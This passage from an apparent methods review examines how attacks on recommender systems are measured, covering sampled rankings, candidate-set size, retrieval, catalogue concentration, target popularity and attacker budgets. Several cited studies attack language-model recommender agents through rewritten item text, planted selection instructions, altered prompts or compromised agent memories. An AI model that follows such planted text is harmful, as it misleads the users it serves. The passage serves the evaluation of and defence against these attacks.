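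If a full ranking takes too much computation, the experimenter can try to estimate its result from a sample. Krichene and Rendle's simplest correction scales up the target's sampled rank before applying the measure. If the target ranks s-th among m sampled candidates and the full ranking has n items, its estimated full rank is 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1) / (m − 1).

For a target in 1,001st place, sampling nine random competitors gives an estimated rank of 1 when the target comes first among them, 1,112 when it comes second, and so on. These estimates average exactly 1,001. The corrected hit ratio at 10 is still wrong, because every first place counts as a hit and the target comes first 39% of the time. With 99 competitors, second place gives an estimated rank of 102, so again only first places count as hits, but they are so rare that the correction lowers the hit ratio at 10 from 46% to 0.003%, close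 to the true value of zero.

Krichene and Rendle's more elaborate correction assigns a value to each sampled rank to minimise the squared bias plus a multiple of the variance, and the experimenter has to choose the multiple. In the MovieLens experiment, corrected measures identified the better of two recommenders more often than uncorrected ones, although they varied more from one sample to the next. Krichene and Rendle still recommend avoiding sampling wherever possible.

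In *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2023) derive an estimator that sets the weight of the variance from the number of test users, so the weight needs no tuning. They also explain why no estimator can make up for a very small sample. An item that ranks first among 100 candidates from a catalogue of 10,000 is probably in roughly the top 100 overall, but the sample cannot show whether it is in the top ten. This "blind spot", as they call it, covers the top positions that attackers aim for.

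They propose enlarging the sample only where it is uninformative. Whenever the item ranks first, the procedure doubles the candidate set until another item outranks it or the set reaches a ceiling, which they suggest setting by default at 10% to 15% of the catalogue. The method would suit attack tests on recommenders that need little compute to score items, because most users whose lists the target has no chance of reaching would need no further sampling after the first small sample.

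### Ten candidates, or five

Recommenders built from language models often rank the smallest candidate sets. In *Get the Agents Drunk*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the target's description to attack AgentCF, the system of user and item agents, and two of its variants. For each user, the recommender ranked the target and nine random items the user had not interacted with. The researchers chose this number because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

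On the CD data, AgentCF put the target first for 5% of users before the attack and 40% after it. Across the three recommenders and three product categories, the rate was between 1% and 5% without the attack and between 13% and 49% with it. A random ordering would put the target first for 10% of users, so the weakest result, 13%, is barely above chance. The low rates without the attack may be partly due to the prompt templates, which list the target last.

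Yang, Yu and colleagues' target ranked first among ten candidates for 40% of users, close to the 39% expected for a target that ranked 1,001st among all items for everybody. But the 1,001st-place target would be in the top three for 95% of users, and theirs was in the top three for only 43%. This suggests that the attack either works almost completely on a user or fails. Where it worked, the target might have beaten far more than nine items.

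Ranking the target among only ten items does not reveal how many other items in the catalogue would rank above it. A target that ranks below 1% of the catalogue still comes first 91% of the time when the other nine items are drawn at random. In the full CD catalogue of 73,713 albums, 1% is about 737. Yang, Yu and colleagues used a sample of 777 albums and about 100 users. In that sample, 1% is about eight albums, which could still fill most of a ten-item page.

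In *VirusCascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack with 100 candidates per user: 99 random items and one the user had chosen. Their measure of exposure assumes that the target is in the set. On AgentCF and the CD data, the attack put the target in the top ten for none of the users and in the top 20 for 1%. On the variant that also retrieves older memories, it put the target in the top 20 for 38%. The comparison with the ten-item results is not controlled, because Hao and colleagues also used a different language model, different users and targets that few people had bought. Still, it shows that a 40% success rate among ten candidates guarantees little about success in other settings.

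Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use even fewer options in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* Their benchmark tests agents that choose a paper, a product or a job applicant from about five options. One of the weaker options carries planted text, such as a false endorsement or an instruction to select it. They kept the sets small to control how much better the best option was, and they list this as a limitation because real systems often choose from huge collections. A random choice among five options would pick the manipulated one 20% of the time.

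Set size also affects ranking accuracy. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), every model ranked less accurately as the number of candidates grew from 10 to 30.

### Why the sets are small, and who is in them

Full rankings take a lot of computation even for conventional recommenders. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) gives the example of a test on the Rees46 shopping data that requires ranking 172,756 items 887,369 times, which means computing about 153 billion scores. Matrix factorisation computes each score with a short multiplication, but a language model has to process the text of the items. At 50 words per description, the full CD catalogue comes to about 3.7 million words for each user.

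Small sets can also be realistic. *StealthRank* (2025) tests attacks on lists of eight or ten items. It targets only the reranking stage, which it says typically handles between 8 and 100 items in practice. In *SCI-Defense* (2026), the language model ranks ten candidates from a retriever for almost every query. Limiting computing time is therefore a good reason to use a short list, but it does not explain filling the list with random items, since ten retrieved items take no longer to read than ten random ones.

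The choice of competitors can matter as much as their number. *Widespread Flaws* notes that uniform sampling cannot supply strong competitors when the catalogue is much larger than the sample. Drawing popular items more often makes the test harder, but the results still differ from those of a full ranking, according to the 2024 survey *Negative Sampling in Recommendation*.

*Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026) shows how easy random competitors can be. Its language models had to find a student's next learning activity among 20 candidates. With random competitors, the right answer was usually the only candidate on the same topic as the previous activity. A simple rule that counted shared words in the names scored at most 5.6 percentage points below the language models on each of the four datasets. With harder competitors, none of the four model sizes got more than 9% right on two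 of the datasets, where guessing would get 5%.

That experiment concerns accuracy, but Tang and colleagues found a similar dependence for manipulation, whose success varied with how good the strongest competitor was. In their recruitment test, they planted an instruction to select a particular applicant. When this applicant met one criterion fewer than the strongest competitor, the rate at which GPT-4o chose the applicant rose from 13% to 38.5%. When the applicant met two fewer, the rate stayed at 0.5%.

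### Retrieval times ranking

A test that places the target in every candidate set covers only the ranking stage. The share of all users who see the target also depends on retrieval:

total exposure = P(target reaches the ranking stage) × P(target enters the top K, given that it got there)

If retrieval puts the target in the candidate sets of 200 out of 10,000 users (2%) and the ranking stage then shows it to 80 of those 200 (40%), total exposure is 0.8%.

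*The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) derives the same decomposition for accuracy. When the experimenter hides one item per user, the expected NDCG equals the probability that the hidden item reaches the ranking model, multiplied by the expected NDCG among users whose hidden item reaches it. Because NDCG cannot exceed 1, the expected NDCG cannot exceed that probability, however good the ranking model is.

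On eight datasets of products, films and news, the 100 retrieved candidates contained the item the user had chosen only 2% to 19% of the time, which set a low ceiling on ranking accuracy. On Amazon's film data, a language model's NDCG at 10 was 0.104 when Wang put the chosen item into every candidate set, and 0.007 when the model ranked the candidates as retrieved. The drop was 92% to 95% on the three main datasets. Wang notes that production systems may have better retrieval than these experiments.

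Retrieval is even less likely to select an unpopular target than an item the user wants. In the Amazon film data, retrieval selects 100 candidates per user from 53,709 items, so the average item is a candidate for only 0.19% of users. With a 40% success rate in the ranking stage, the target would reach about 0.07% of users, or seven in 10,000.

The first factor must be based on the candidates given to the ranking model. Most of Wang's language models received only the first 30 of the 100 retrieved candidates. On the film data, the chosen item was among those 30 for 1.1% of users, compared with 3.0% for all 100.

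The second factor must be measured on users whose candidate sets contain the target after retrieval. A 40% success rate from an experiment that inserts the target into every candidate set is an average over all users, most of whom would never have had it as a candidate. Total exposure could be anywhere from zero, if the attack works on none of the 2% of users whom retrieval reaches, to 2%, if it works on all of them. The figure of 0.8% assumes that the attack succeeds equally often on users whom retrieval reaches and those it doesn't, and that retrieved competitors are no harder to beat than the ones in the test.

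An attack can also work mainly on the first factor. Suppose it raises the target's chance of retrieval from 2% to 20% and leaves its success in the ranking stage at 5%. Total exposure rises from 0.1% to 1%, more than the 0.8% that the other attack achieved. A test that always inserts the target would record 5% before and after, and would miss the attack. Reporting both factors with and without the attack avoids this.

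Some newer recommenders have no separate candidate set. *AlignPoison* (2026) explains that generative recommenders produce the next item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces a word, instead of scoring a fixed list. In principle, the target then competes with every other item in the catalogue, and the experimenter can count how often the target appears in the generated recommendations.

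## Catalogue concentration and the choice of target items

How much an attack achieves depends on the number of users and how concentrated their choices are, even if the target always competes against the same number of items. A catalogue of 10,000 films can have a thousand viewers or a million, and nearly all of them may watch the same fifty films, or they may spread their viewing over thousands. The result also depends on how popular the target was before the attack.

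### Four measures on one table

In this invented table, a 1 means that the user has watched the film.

| User | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 4 | 1 | | | |
| 5 | 1 | | | |
| 6 | 1 | | | |
| *Views* | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Space size is the number of cells, 6 users × 4 films = 24. Shape is the number of users per item, 6 / 4 = 1.5. Density is the share of cells that contain an interaction, 12 / 24 = 50%.

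Real tables are much emptier. The four datasets in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) have densities ranging from 0.009% for the review site Epinions to 2.7% for a MovieLens dataset. Density depends on how researchers prepare the data. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) reports a density of 4.8% for the same MovieLens dataset because it keeps about a million interactions, while the 2023 paper keeps 575,281.

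The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the interactions are spread over the items. Sort the n items from least to most popular, and let cᵢ be the number of interactions with the i-th item and c the total. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 × Σ (n + 1 − i) / (n + 1) × cᵢ / c, summed over i from 1 to n

For the four films, the sum is 4/5 × 1/12 + 3/5 × 2/12 + 2/5 × 3/12 + 1/5 × 6/12 = 0.367, so the Gini coefficient is 0.27. Sorting the films from most to least popular would give −0.27. A catalogue of equally popular items has a coefficient of 0. If one item had all the interactions, the coefficient would be (n − 1) / (n + 1), which is 0.6 for four films and almost 1 for a large catalogue.

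Applied to users instead of items, the formula measures how unequal their activity is, and here it gives 0.26. In *The Datasets Dilemma*, Chin, Chen and Cong (2022) sorted 51 public datasets into five groups and found that interactions were usually spread more evenly over users than over items in all five. A popular film can get millions of views, far more than the number of films any one person can watch.

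"Concentration" can refer to two of these properties. It often means inequality of popularity, which the item Gini measures, but Hu and colleagues use "catalog concentration" for the number of users per item in their agent-based system. Either can change while the other stays fixed. In the table, giving each film three of the twelve views would change the Gini but not the number of users per item, while duplicating every user along with their viewing history would change the number of users per item but not the Gini.

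| Catalogue | Space size | Density | Users per film | Item Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Three views per film | 24 | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Every user doubled | 48 | 50% | 3 | 0.27 |

A paper that reports the effect of "concentration" therefore needs to say which of the two it varied.

### 97,200 simulated attacks

Deldjoo and colleagues (2020) examined how the success of an attack relates to six properties of the dataset: space size, shape, density, the item and user Gini coefficients, and the standard deviation of the ratings. The complete results are in Merra's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021).

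The study drew 600 random sub-samples from each of three datasets: film ratings from MovieLens, business ratings from Yelp, and play counts from the music service Last.fm, converted to ratings. For each sample, the procedure picked 100 to 2,500 users and 100 to 2,500 items.

They then ran six attacks (random, love-hate, bandwagon, popular, average and perfect-knowledge), which differ in how they fill the rest of a fake profile. The recommenders were a matrix factorisation model and two neighbour methods, one that compares users and one that compares items. With three attack sizes, this came to 97,200 simulations.

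For each combination of dataset, attack and recommender, they fitted a linear regression:

gain = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₆x₆ + error

The gain is the increase in the target hit ratio at 10, averaged over the targets. Each x is one of the six properties minus its average, so θ₀ is the expected gain on an average sample. The coefficients θ minimize the sum of squared errors. Space size, shape and density enter the model as base-10 logarithms, so doubling one of them changes the predicted gain by 0.30 times its coefficient.

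The published coefficients are for attacks in which the number of fake users is 1% of the number of genuine users. The table gives the coefficients for the random attack, with those not statistically significant at the 5% level in parentheses.

| Recommender | Data | Average gain | Density | Users per item | Space size | Item Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User neighbours | MovieLens | 0.179 | −0.189 | 0.184 | −0.063 | (−0.102) |
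| User neighbours | Yelp | 0.609 | −0.316 | 0.248 | (0.041) | (−0.485) |
| User neighbours | Last.fm | 0.717 | −1.546 | 0.288 | −0.629 | 1.753 |
| Item neighbours | MovieLens | 0.262 | −0.174 | 0.139 | (0.008) | (−0.305) |
| Item neighbours | Yelp | 0.610 | −0.376 | 0.198 | (0.003) | (−0.241) |
| Item neighbours | Last.fm | 0.715 | −1.366 | (0.125) | −0.520 | 1.784 |
| Matrix factorisation | MovieLens | 0.482 | −0.274 | 0.207 | 0.040 | (0.102) |
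| Matrix factorisation | Yelp | 0.524 | 0.393 | 0.275 | 0.368 | −1.270 |
| Matrix factorisation | Last.fm | 0.688 | −1.047 | (0.192) | −0.368 | 1.355 |

Over all six attacks, the six properties explained between 65.5% and 91.3% of the variation in the gain.

Higher density was usually associated with a smaller gain. In the first row, doubling the density lowers the predicted gain by about 6 percentage points. According to Merra, this is because more genuine ratings make the similarities between users or items more accurate, so fake profiles distort them less. Matrix factorisation on Yelp is an exception, since higher density was associated with a larger gain in five of the six attacks.

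A higher number of users per item was associated with a larger gain in all 54 regressions, though not always significantly. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that a target has fewer items to overtake when the catalogue is small relative to the number of users.

When Deldjoo and colleagues analysed each dataset separately, the Gini coefficients were significant mainly for matrix factorisation, and the direction of their effect was inconsistent. Raising the item Gini by 0.1 lowers the predicted gain by 13 points on Yelp but raises it by 14 on Last.fm. When they pooled the datasets, the item Gini was no longer significant for matrix factorisation under five of the six attacks, but it became significant for both neighbour methods in most cases.

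The standard deviation of the ratings was significant in four of the 54 regressions. At the 5% level, two or three would be expected by chance.

### Do these properties cause the difference?

Deldjoo and colleagues present the regression as a test of whether data characteristics *cause* variations in attack performance, and their abstract says the results can help a system designer understand that cause. A close fit is not enough to show causation. The researchers chose the numbers of users and items at random, but they did not set the density or the Gini coefficients, which varied from sample to sample along with the samples' other characteristics.

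Density and size in particular were related. The sparsest Last.fm sample was ten times as dense as the full dataset, which suggests that the procedure dropped users and items left without ratings. If every remaining user has at least one rating, the density cannot be lower than one divided by the number of items, so very small samples have to be dense. The smallest Last.fm sample had 168 cells and, judging by the range of shapes, at most 14 items, so a top-ten list would cover most of its catalogue.

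In the Last.fm results for the random attack on the user-neighbour method, the coefficients imply that moving from the densest to the sparsest sample raises the predicted gain by 205 percentage points if nothing else changes. Moving from the smallest to the largest sample lowers it by 223. Neither change is possible, since a hit ratio cannot rise by more than 100 points. The formula still fits the samples because small ones tended to be dense, so the two terms largely cancel. The coefficients are therefore not evidence that a platform could gain that much protection by collecting more ratings for the same catalogue.

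The coefficient for users per item has a different problem because the regression combines the effects of several changes into it. In a table with a million cells and a density of 1%, 1,000 users and 1,000 items give an average of ten interactions per user and ten per item. With 2,000 users and 500 items, the averages are five per user and twenty per item, an effect of shape that Chin and colleagues also describe. The attacker's budget, set at 1% of the users, also doubles from 10 fake accounts to 20, and a top-ten list covers 2% of the catalogue instead of 1%.

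The pooled regression gives each dataset its own intercept, and these intercepts are almost identical to the average gains in the separate regressions. The six properties therefore explain differences between samples of the same dataset, not between datasets. The MovieLens and Last.fm samples had similar average densities, 1.9% and 1.6%, but the average gain in the user-neighbour rows of the table is four times as large on Last.fm.

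The thesis sets the number of targets at 0.05% of the items in each sample, or about one item in a sample of 2,500. This percentage is probably a misprint, because the thesis also describes taking equal numbers of targets from four popularity groups, which requires at least four targets. This uncertainty about the number of targets also limits what readers can conclude.

A more direct test of density would start from one table and delete a random share of the interactions, keeping the users, the items and the number of fake accounts the same. A test of the item Gini could move interactions from popular items to unpopular ones without changing the total. The regression is good evidence that the same attack can have very different effects on different catalogues, but it does not show which property is responsible.

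### Noise in the model instead of fake accounts

Density was also associated with robustness in an experiment without fake users. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020) added noise directly to a matrix factorisation model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it fits to each user and item. An algorithm chose the noise to do as much damage as possible within a set limit. The aim was to find out how easily small changes in these numbers, such as those from an update with new users, could ruin the recommendations, rather than to imitate an intruder.

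One experiment used ten versions of a MovieLens dataset, made by removing users and items with fewer interactions than a threshold that rose from 10 to 100. The noise cut ordinary NDCG by 43.8% in a version with a density of 5.1% and by 28.9% in one with a density of 13.9%.

The link between density and loss was much weaker for a model trained to withstand such noise. In the fitted lines, an increase of ten percentage points in density was associated with a loss 9.6 points smaller for the ordinary model and 0.4 points smaller for the defended one. Any effect of the catalogue can therefore depend on the defence.

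This design separates the properties even less than the regression does, because raising the threshold makes the table both denser and smaller and leaves only active users and popular items. Anelli and colleagues report that the damage fell with density and rose with space size, but in these ten versions both findings could reflect the same change. The experiment also measures general damage to the recommendations, so it does not show whether a dense catalogue makes a particular item harder to promote.

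### Popular and unpopular targets

Within a single catalogue, the choice of target can affect the result as much as the choice of dataset. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tested this on data from Gowalla, a social network where users checked in at places they visited. The data covered about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. The attackers added 131 fake users, equal to 1% of the genuine ones, and prepared their profiles on a matrix factorisation model.

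The researchers divided the venues into four popularity bands and sampled sets of five targets from them. They counted a hit if at least one of the five appeared in a user's top 50. The table shows the results when the victim was also a matrix factorisation model.

| Popularity band | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after | Absolute gain | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (top 5% of venues) | 10.14% | 14.05% | 3.91 points | 1.4 |
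| Upper torso (next 20%) | 3.45% | 5.90% | 2.45 points | 1.7 |
| Lower torso (next 25%) | 0.70% | 2.87% | 2.17 points | 4.1 |
| Tail (bottom 50%) | 0.05% | 1.83% | 1.78 points | 37 |

Popular targets are easier to promote by absolute gain, since the attack on them reached about 510 additional users, compared with about 230 for tail targets. Tail targets are easier to promote by relative gain, because their hit ratio grew 37-fold and that of popular targets only 1.4-fold. The tail's clean hit ratio is so small that, from rounding alone, its true growth factor could be anywhere from 33 to 41.

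Tang, Wen and Wang conclude that unpopular items are much harder to promote, perhaps because their embeddings lie further from those of genuine users. A lack of fake activity does not explain the difficulty, since the average venue in the data had about 38 check-ins and 131 fake users could easily outnumber the genuine visitors of a typical tail venue. The researchers had removed venues with fewer than 15 check-ins, so even the tail contained no truly obscure ones.

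The pattern also depends on the victim model. With NCF, a neural recommender, the absolute gain was 0.77 points for head items, 1.57 for tail items and 2.90 for the upper torso. With a method based on item neighbours, head items gained 10.56 points and tail items 1.25. Testing only popular targets would have made NCF look far more robust than the neighbour method, although their results on the tail were similar.

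Unpopular targets do not always have the larger relative gain either. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* tested an attack that inserts one or two items into the histories of genuine users. The paper used five datasets and four recommenders that predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. It divided items by popularity into a head (the top 20%), a tail (the bottom 20%) and a middle (the rest), and measured target NDCG at 10, averaged over five targets per band.

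For the recommender NARM on MovieLens, it rose from 0.202 to 0.639 in the head, from 0.037 to 0.241 in the middle and from 0.005 to 0.008 in the tail. The head gained more than the tail both absolutely and relatively, as it did in 15 of the 16 comparisons where the tail's clean value was above zero. The exception probably comes from a misprint of 0.121 for 0.012, since the lower value fits the paper's overall result for that recommender.

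The middle band had a larger relative gain than the head in all 20 comparisons. In this experiment, items with some following but few recommendations had the largest relative gains, while the least popular items gained very little. Relative gain therefore does not simply fall as popularity rises.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to one cause. They use different attacks, recommenders and measures, and they define the tail differently. The least popular half of the Gowalla venues includes many items that would fall in the 2024 paper's middle band.

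Popularity also affects comparisons between attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) proposes a technique to make poisoning attacks transfer better to recommenders other than the one they were prepared on. Every method it tested did worse on unpopular targets. The paper reports that adding the technique to the RevAdv attack against a matrix factorisation model improved results by 30% for popular targets and 600% for unpopular ones. The 600% is relative to a weaker starting result, so it does not mean that the improved attack showed unpopular items to more people than popular ones.

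### How the sampling rule sets the result

An average over target items depends on how many of them come from each band. The NARM results on MovieLens can be used to calculate the average that each sampling rule would give for the same attack.

| How the experimenter picks targets | Expected NDCG before | Expected NDCG after |
|---|---|---|
| From the top 20% | 0.202 | 0.639 |
| Equal numbers from the three bands | 0.081 | 0.296 |
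| At random from the whole catalogue | 0.064 | 0.274 |
| At random from the bottom 80% | 0.029 | 0.183 |
| From the bottom 20% | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The third row matches the paper's result for 15 randomly chosen targets. Tail items make up a fifth of such a sample on average but contribute only about 0.3% of the gain, so the average does not show that the attack hardly worked on them.

The word "cold" does not specify how items were sampled. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* picks ten "cold items" at random from the bottom 80%. On average, three quarters of those would fall into the middle band of the 2024 experiment, where the attack worked well. The same percentage band also covers different interaction counts in different datasets. The least popular film in the invented table has one view, but once every film has three views, each film in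 the bottom quarter of the catalogue has three. A paper should therefore report the range of interaction counts in each band along with the band's boundaries.

When attacks target a particular group of users, as those of Mao and colleagues do, the target item's popularity within that group matters too, because a film that is obscure on the site as a whole may already be a favourite in the group.

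The direction of the attack changes which targets are informative. A nuke attack on the Gowalla tail could lower the hit ratio by at most 0.05 percentage points, because hardly any users saw those venues before the attack. A test with such targets would make almost any recommender look robust against demotion.

An experiment with fewer targets is more likely to miss a weakness. Suppose an attack works on one item in ten. Five randomly chosen targets will include none of the vulnerable items 59% of the time, compared with 12% for twenty targets and 0.5% for fifty. If the vulnerable items are mostly in one band, sampling within each band finds them more efficiently.

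Even with enough targets, an average over them can hide uneven risks, just as an average over users can. If ten targets gain five percentage points on average, one may have gained fifty and the others nothing. Repeating the training with other random starting points does not reveal this, because the targets stay the same. Tang, Wen and Wang report such repetitions for their comparison of attacks, but these repetitions measure variation between runs, not between targets.

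A usable result therefore includes the popularity bands and their interaction counts, the number of targets in each band, and how the experimenter drew them. For each band, it also includes the target hit ratio before and after the attack and how that ratio varies across individual targets, such as the median and range. If the appearance of any item from a target set counts as a hit, as in the Gowalla experiment, the variation has to be measured across several independently drawn sets.

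## Where the attacker sits, what it knows and what it may spend

Attackers differ in position, knowledge and budget. One opens 131 accounts, another rewrites a single product description, and a third takes over a quarter of a system's agents. Attacks with the same success rate can therefore pose very different threats.

### Five places to attack from

In most poisoning experiments, the attacker controls fake accounts and chooses what they click, buy or rate. The attack takes effect at the next training run and can influence both retrieval and ranking if both learn from interactions. Researchers usually state the budget as a percentage of genuine users and limit the number of items per account. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the default is 1% of users, and each fake account interacts with as many items as the average genuine user (38 on MovieLens).

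Even a budget given as a percentage of users can be ambiguous. Mao and colleagues gave their attacker ten accounts on Amazon's book data and called this 0.1%, because they counted only the half of the users whose data the attacker had. They trained the victim model on data from all 21,965 users, so the ten accounts were 0.046% of the total.

An attacker may instead alter the profiles of real users. In *CheatAgent*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied recommenders that pass a user's history to a language model as part of a prompt. When the model ranks items, their attacker adds items to that history or words to the instructions around it. The budget limits the number of changes to one prompt, so it leaves out the effort of gaining access. To reach 10,000 users this way, the attacker must alter 10,000 prompts. Tang and colleagues exclude such attacks because the attacker would first have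 to break into people's accounts, which they consider a separate security problem.

Sellers control the text and pictures of their own items. Changing a description affects ranking in any system that reads it, and also affects retrieval if that stage uses text. Papers often count the budget as one edited item, which gives little information about the size of the edit. Hao and colleagues let their attacker rewrite the target's description but not its title, category or tags. On the CD data, the rewritten text had a word-overlap score of 0.32 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other attacks in their comparison change only single characters, but each attack still counts as one edited description. For pictures, the budget is usually a limit on how much the pixel values, or the numbers derived from them, may change.

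In federated training, each user's device, called a client, keeps the user's history and trains the shared model on it locally. The client sends the resulting model changes to a server, which combines them with those from other clients. An attacker who controls a client can send any changes. Wang and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, in which a fake account influences the model only through its clicks and ratings.

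In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker 0.1% of the clients on a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users, or about six clients. The attack put the target items in the top five recommendations for every eligible user in the targeted group and for 3.8% of other users. On the same films, Mao and colleagues used a nominal 0.1% of fake accounts, which came to three, and raised the hit ratio at 20 from 5.4% to 6.5%. The two experiments also differ in their recommenders and target groups, so the attacker's position does not explain the whole gap in results. A share of clients does not fully describe the attacker's budget, because the attacker's influence also depends on how often the server requests an update from each client and how large an update it accepts.

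In agent-based recommenders, the attacker may take over user agents, item agents or both, and Hu and colleagues express the budget as the share of each that it controls. Their attacker can replace an agent's instructions or plant text in its memory, which then affects the agent's rankings and what it passes on to other agents. Hao and colleagues' attacker instead uses fake users that behave like ordinary customers. It cannot replace agents' instructions or plant text in their memories, and it cannot read the fake users' memories, which the system writes.

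### Why the budgets do not fit on one axis

| Experiment | Stated budget | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Gowalla | 1% fake users | 131 accounts |
| Mao and colleagues, books | 0.1% fake users | 10 accounts |
| Yan and colleagues, MovieLens | 0.1% malicious clients | About 6 clients that can send any update |
| Hao and colleagues | One description and 5% fake users | 1 text and 5 accounts with at most 6 interactions each |
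| Hu and colleagues | 25% of user agents and 25% of item agents | 25 of 100 user agents and, depending on the catalogue, about 12 to 50 item agents |

The percentages also have different bases. Fake accounts are added to the genuine users and counted as a share of them, while compromised agents replace honest ones and are counted as a share of all agents. If 25 of 100 user agents are compromised, there are 25 attackers to 75 honest users, which would be 33% on the scale used for fake accounts.

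The budgets also scale differently with the size of the platform. If a site becomes ten times as large, a budget of 1% fake users allows ten times as many accounts, while a budget of one edited description stays the same, though ten times as many people may see the edit. An experimenter also can't halve or double a single description to see how the effect changes, and would have to vary the number of edited words or items instead.

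Attacks could be compared on a common scale of cost, but this would require a price for each kind of action, such as creating a fake account or rewriting a description, and those prices differ between platforms and change over time. Wang and colleagues describe cost in terms of the attacker's financial resources, but the attacks they discuss under that heading limit the number of injected users, in one case to a single user, or the number of queries to the system. Mao and colleagues treat the share of fake accounts as the main cost factor. On a platform with a million users, 1% means 10,000 accounts and 0.05% means 500. Mao and colleagues add that a low share still leaves other obstacles, such as registration costs and bot detection.

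Another option is to count changed records, which at least makes fake accounts comparable with each other. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, 1% of the MovieLens users is about 60 accounts. An attack with "1% fake users" therefore adds some 1,100 interactions with 19 items per account, but about 9,100 with 152 items per account.

Records of different kinds can have very different effects, though. Hao and colleagues' attacker changes at most one description and 30 interactions, or 31 records in total. On AgentCF and the CD data, the full attack put the target in the top 20 of 100 candidates for 37.4% of users. Restoring the original description and leaving the fake accounts unchanged reduced that share to 7.1%, so one record made a difference of about 30 percentage points. With the rewritten description and fake accounts that interacted with random items, the share was 13.1%, but this does not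 isolate the effect of the description because the fake accounts were still there.

A third scale divides the exposure gained by the amount spent. On the book data, Mao and colleagues' attack on a matrix factorisation model reached about four people with five accounts and twelve with ten, so exposure rose from 0.8 to 1.2 people per account. On data from the games platform Steam, the hit ratio was 0.83% with both seven and fifteen accounts. If the group had 847 people, which fits the published ratios, the attack reached seven people each time, and exposure fell from 1.0 to about 0.5 people per account. The numbers are small, but they show that exposure per account depends on the budget the experimenter chooses. This measure doesn't put attacks from different placements on one scale either, because it still needs a unit of spending.

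### What "black-box" covers

A white-box attacker knows the victim model, including its trained parameters, and usually its data, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Many kinds of partial knowledge fall between these two, and the labels used in papers do not reliably distinguish them.

| Experiment | Label in the paper | What the attacker has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Black-box | All or part of the genuine interactions |
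| *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* | Gray-box | The genuine interactions |
| Mao and colleagues | Black-box | Half of the data |
| Ning and colleagues | Black-box | The probabilities the model outputs for each query |
| Hao and colleagues | Black-box | Public pages and the recommendations shown to the attacker's own accounts |

None of these attackers knows the victim model, but an attacker with every genuine interaction can train a close imitation of it, unlike one who sees only a few recommendation lists. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* uses "gray-box" for nearly the same situation that Tang and colleagues call "black-box".

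An attacker's position can also give it knowledge of the system. A federated server must send its clients the shared model, so the attacker in Yan and colleagues' work sees the current item embeddings in every training round, though not other users' histories. Outsiders can sometimes learn about the system by querying it. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that trains a copy of the victim model to reproduce its outputs. A report that limits fake accounts but allows unlimited queries therefore only partly limits the attacker's budget.

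### One set of fake accounts, six recommenders

Tang and colleagues tested whether a white-box attack also works on models the attacker does not know. They used the 131 fake accounts from their Gowalla experiment, which they had prepared on a surrogate matrix factorisation model. They added these accounts to the data and trained six recommenders from scratch, including one of the same type as the surrogate. The table gives the increase in the hit ratio at 50, in percentage points, for targets from each popularity band.

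| Victim model | Head | Upper torso | Lower torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (same as surrogate) | 3.91 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| ItemAE, a neural network that compresses each item's list of users | 2.25 | 0.86 | 1.47 | 1.34 |
| NCF, a neural recommender | 0.77 | 2.90 | 1.58 | 1.57 |
| Mult-VAE, a neural network that compresses each user's history | 7.25 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
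| CML, which scores items by distance | 4.36 | 2.31 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| Item neighbours | 10.56 | 5.89 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

For popular targets, the gain was 3.91 points on the surrogate's own model type and ranged from 0.77 to 10.56 on the other five. A platform that relied on the 3.91 figure would have overestimated its risk fivefold if it used NCF and underestimated it by almost two thirds if it used item neighbours. For tail targets, all five gained less than the surrogate's type. No single correction factor converts the white-box figure into the others, because even the order of the victim models changes between popularity bands.

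Similarity between models was also a poor guide to how well an attack would carry over. Tang and colleagues included item neighbours, which has no embeddings, unlike the surrogate, to test whether the attack would work on a different type of model. It was the most affected victim for popular targets, but it was much harder to attack with fake accounts prepared on other surrogates.

Knowledge of the victim still helped. When the victim was matrix factorisation or ItemAE, the accounts that did the most damage were the ones prepared on that same model. The experiment therefore supports two separate statements. For a given victim, a matching surrogate tends to produce a stronger attack. For a given set of fake accounts, success on the surrogate does not predict success elsewhere. (Some earlier attacks transferred poorly partly because they left out a term when calculating how to improve the fake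 accounts.)

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* offers a partial explanation. Let L be the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds, and let θₛ and θᵥ be the parameters of the surrogate and the victim. If the two lie at most a distance ε apart, then

L(θᵥ) ≤ L(θₛ) + ε × ‖∇L(θₛ)‖ + Bε² / 2

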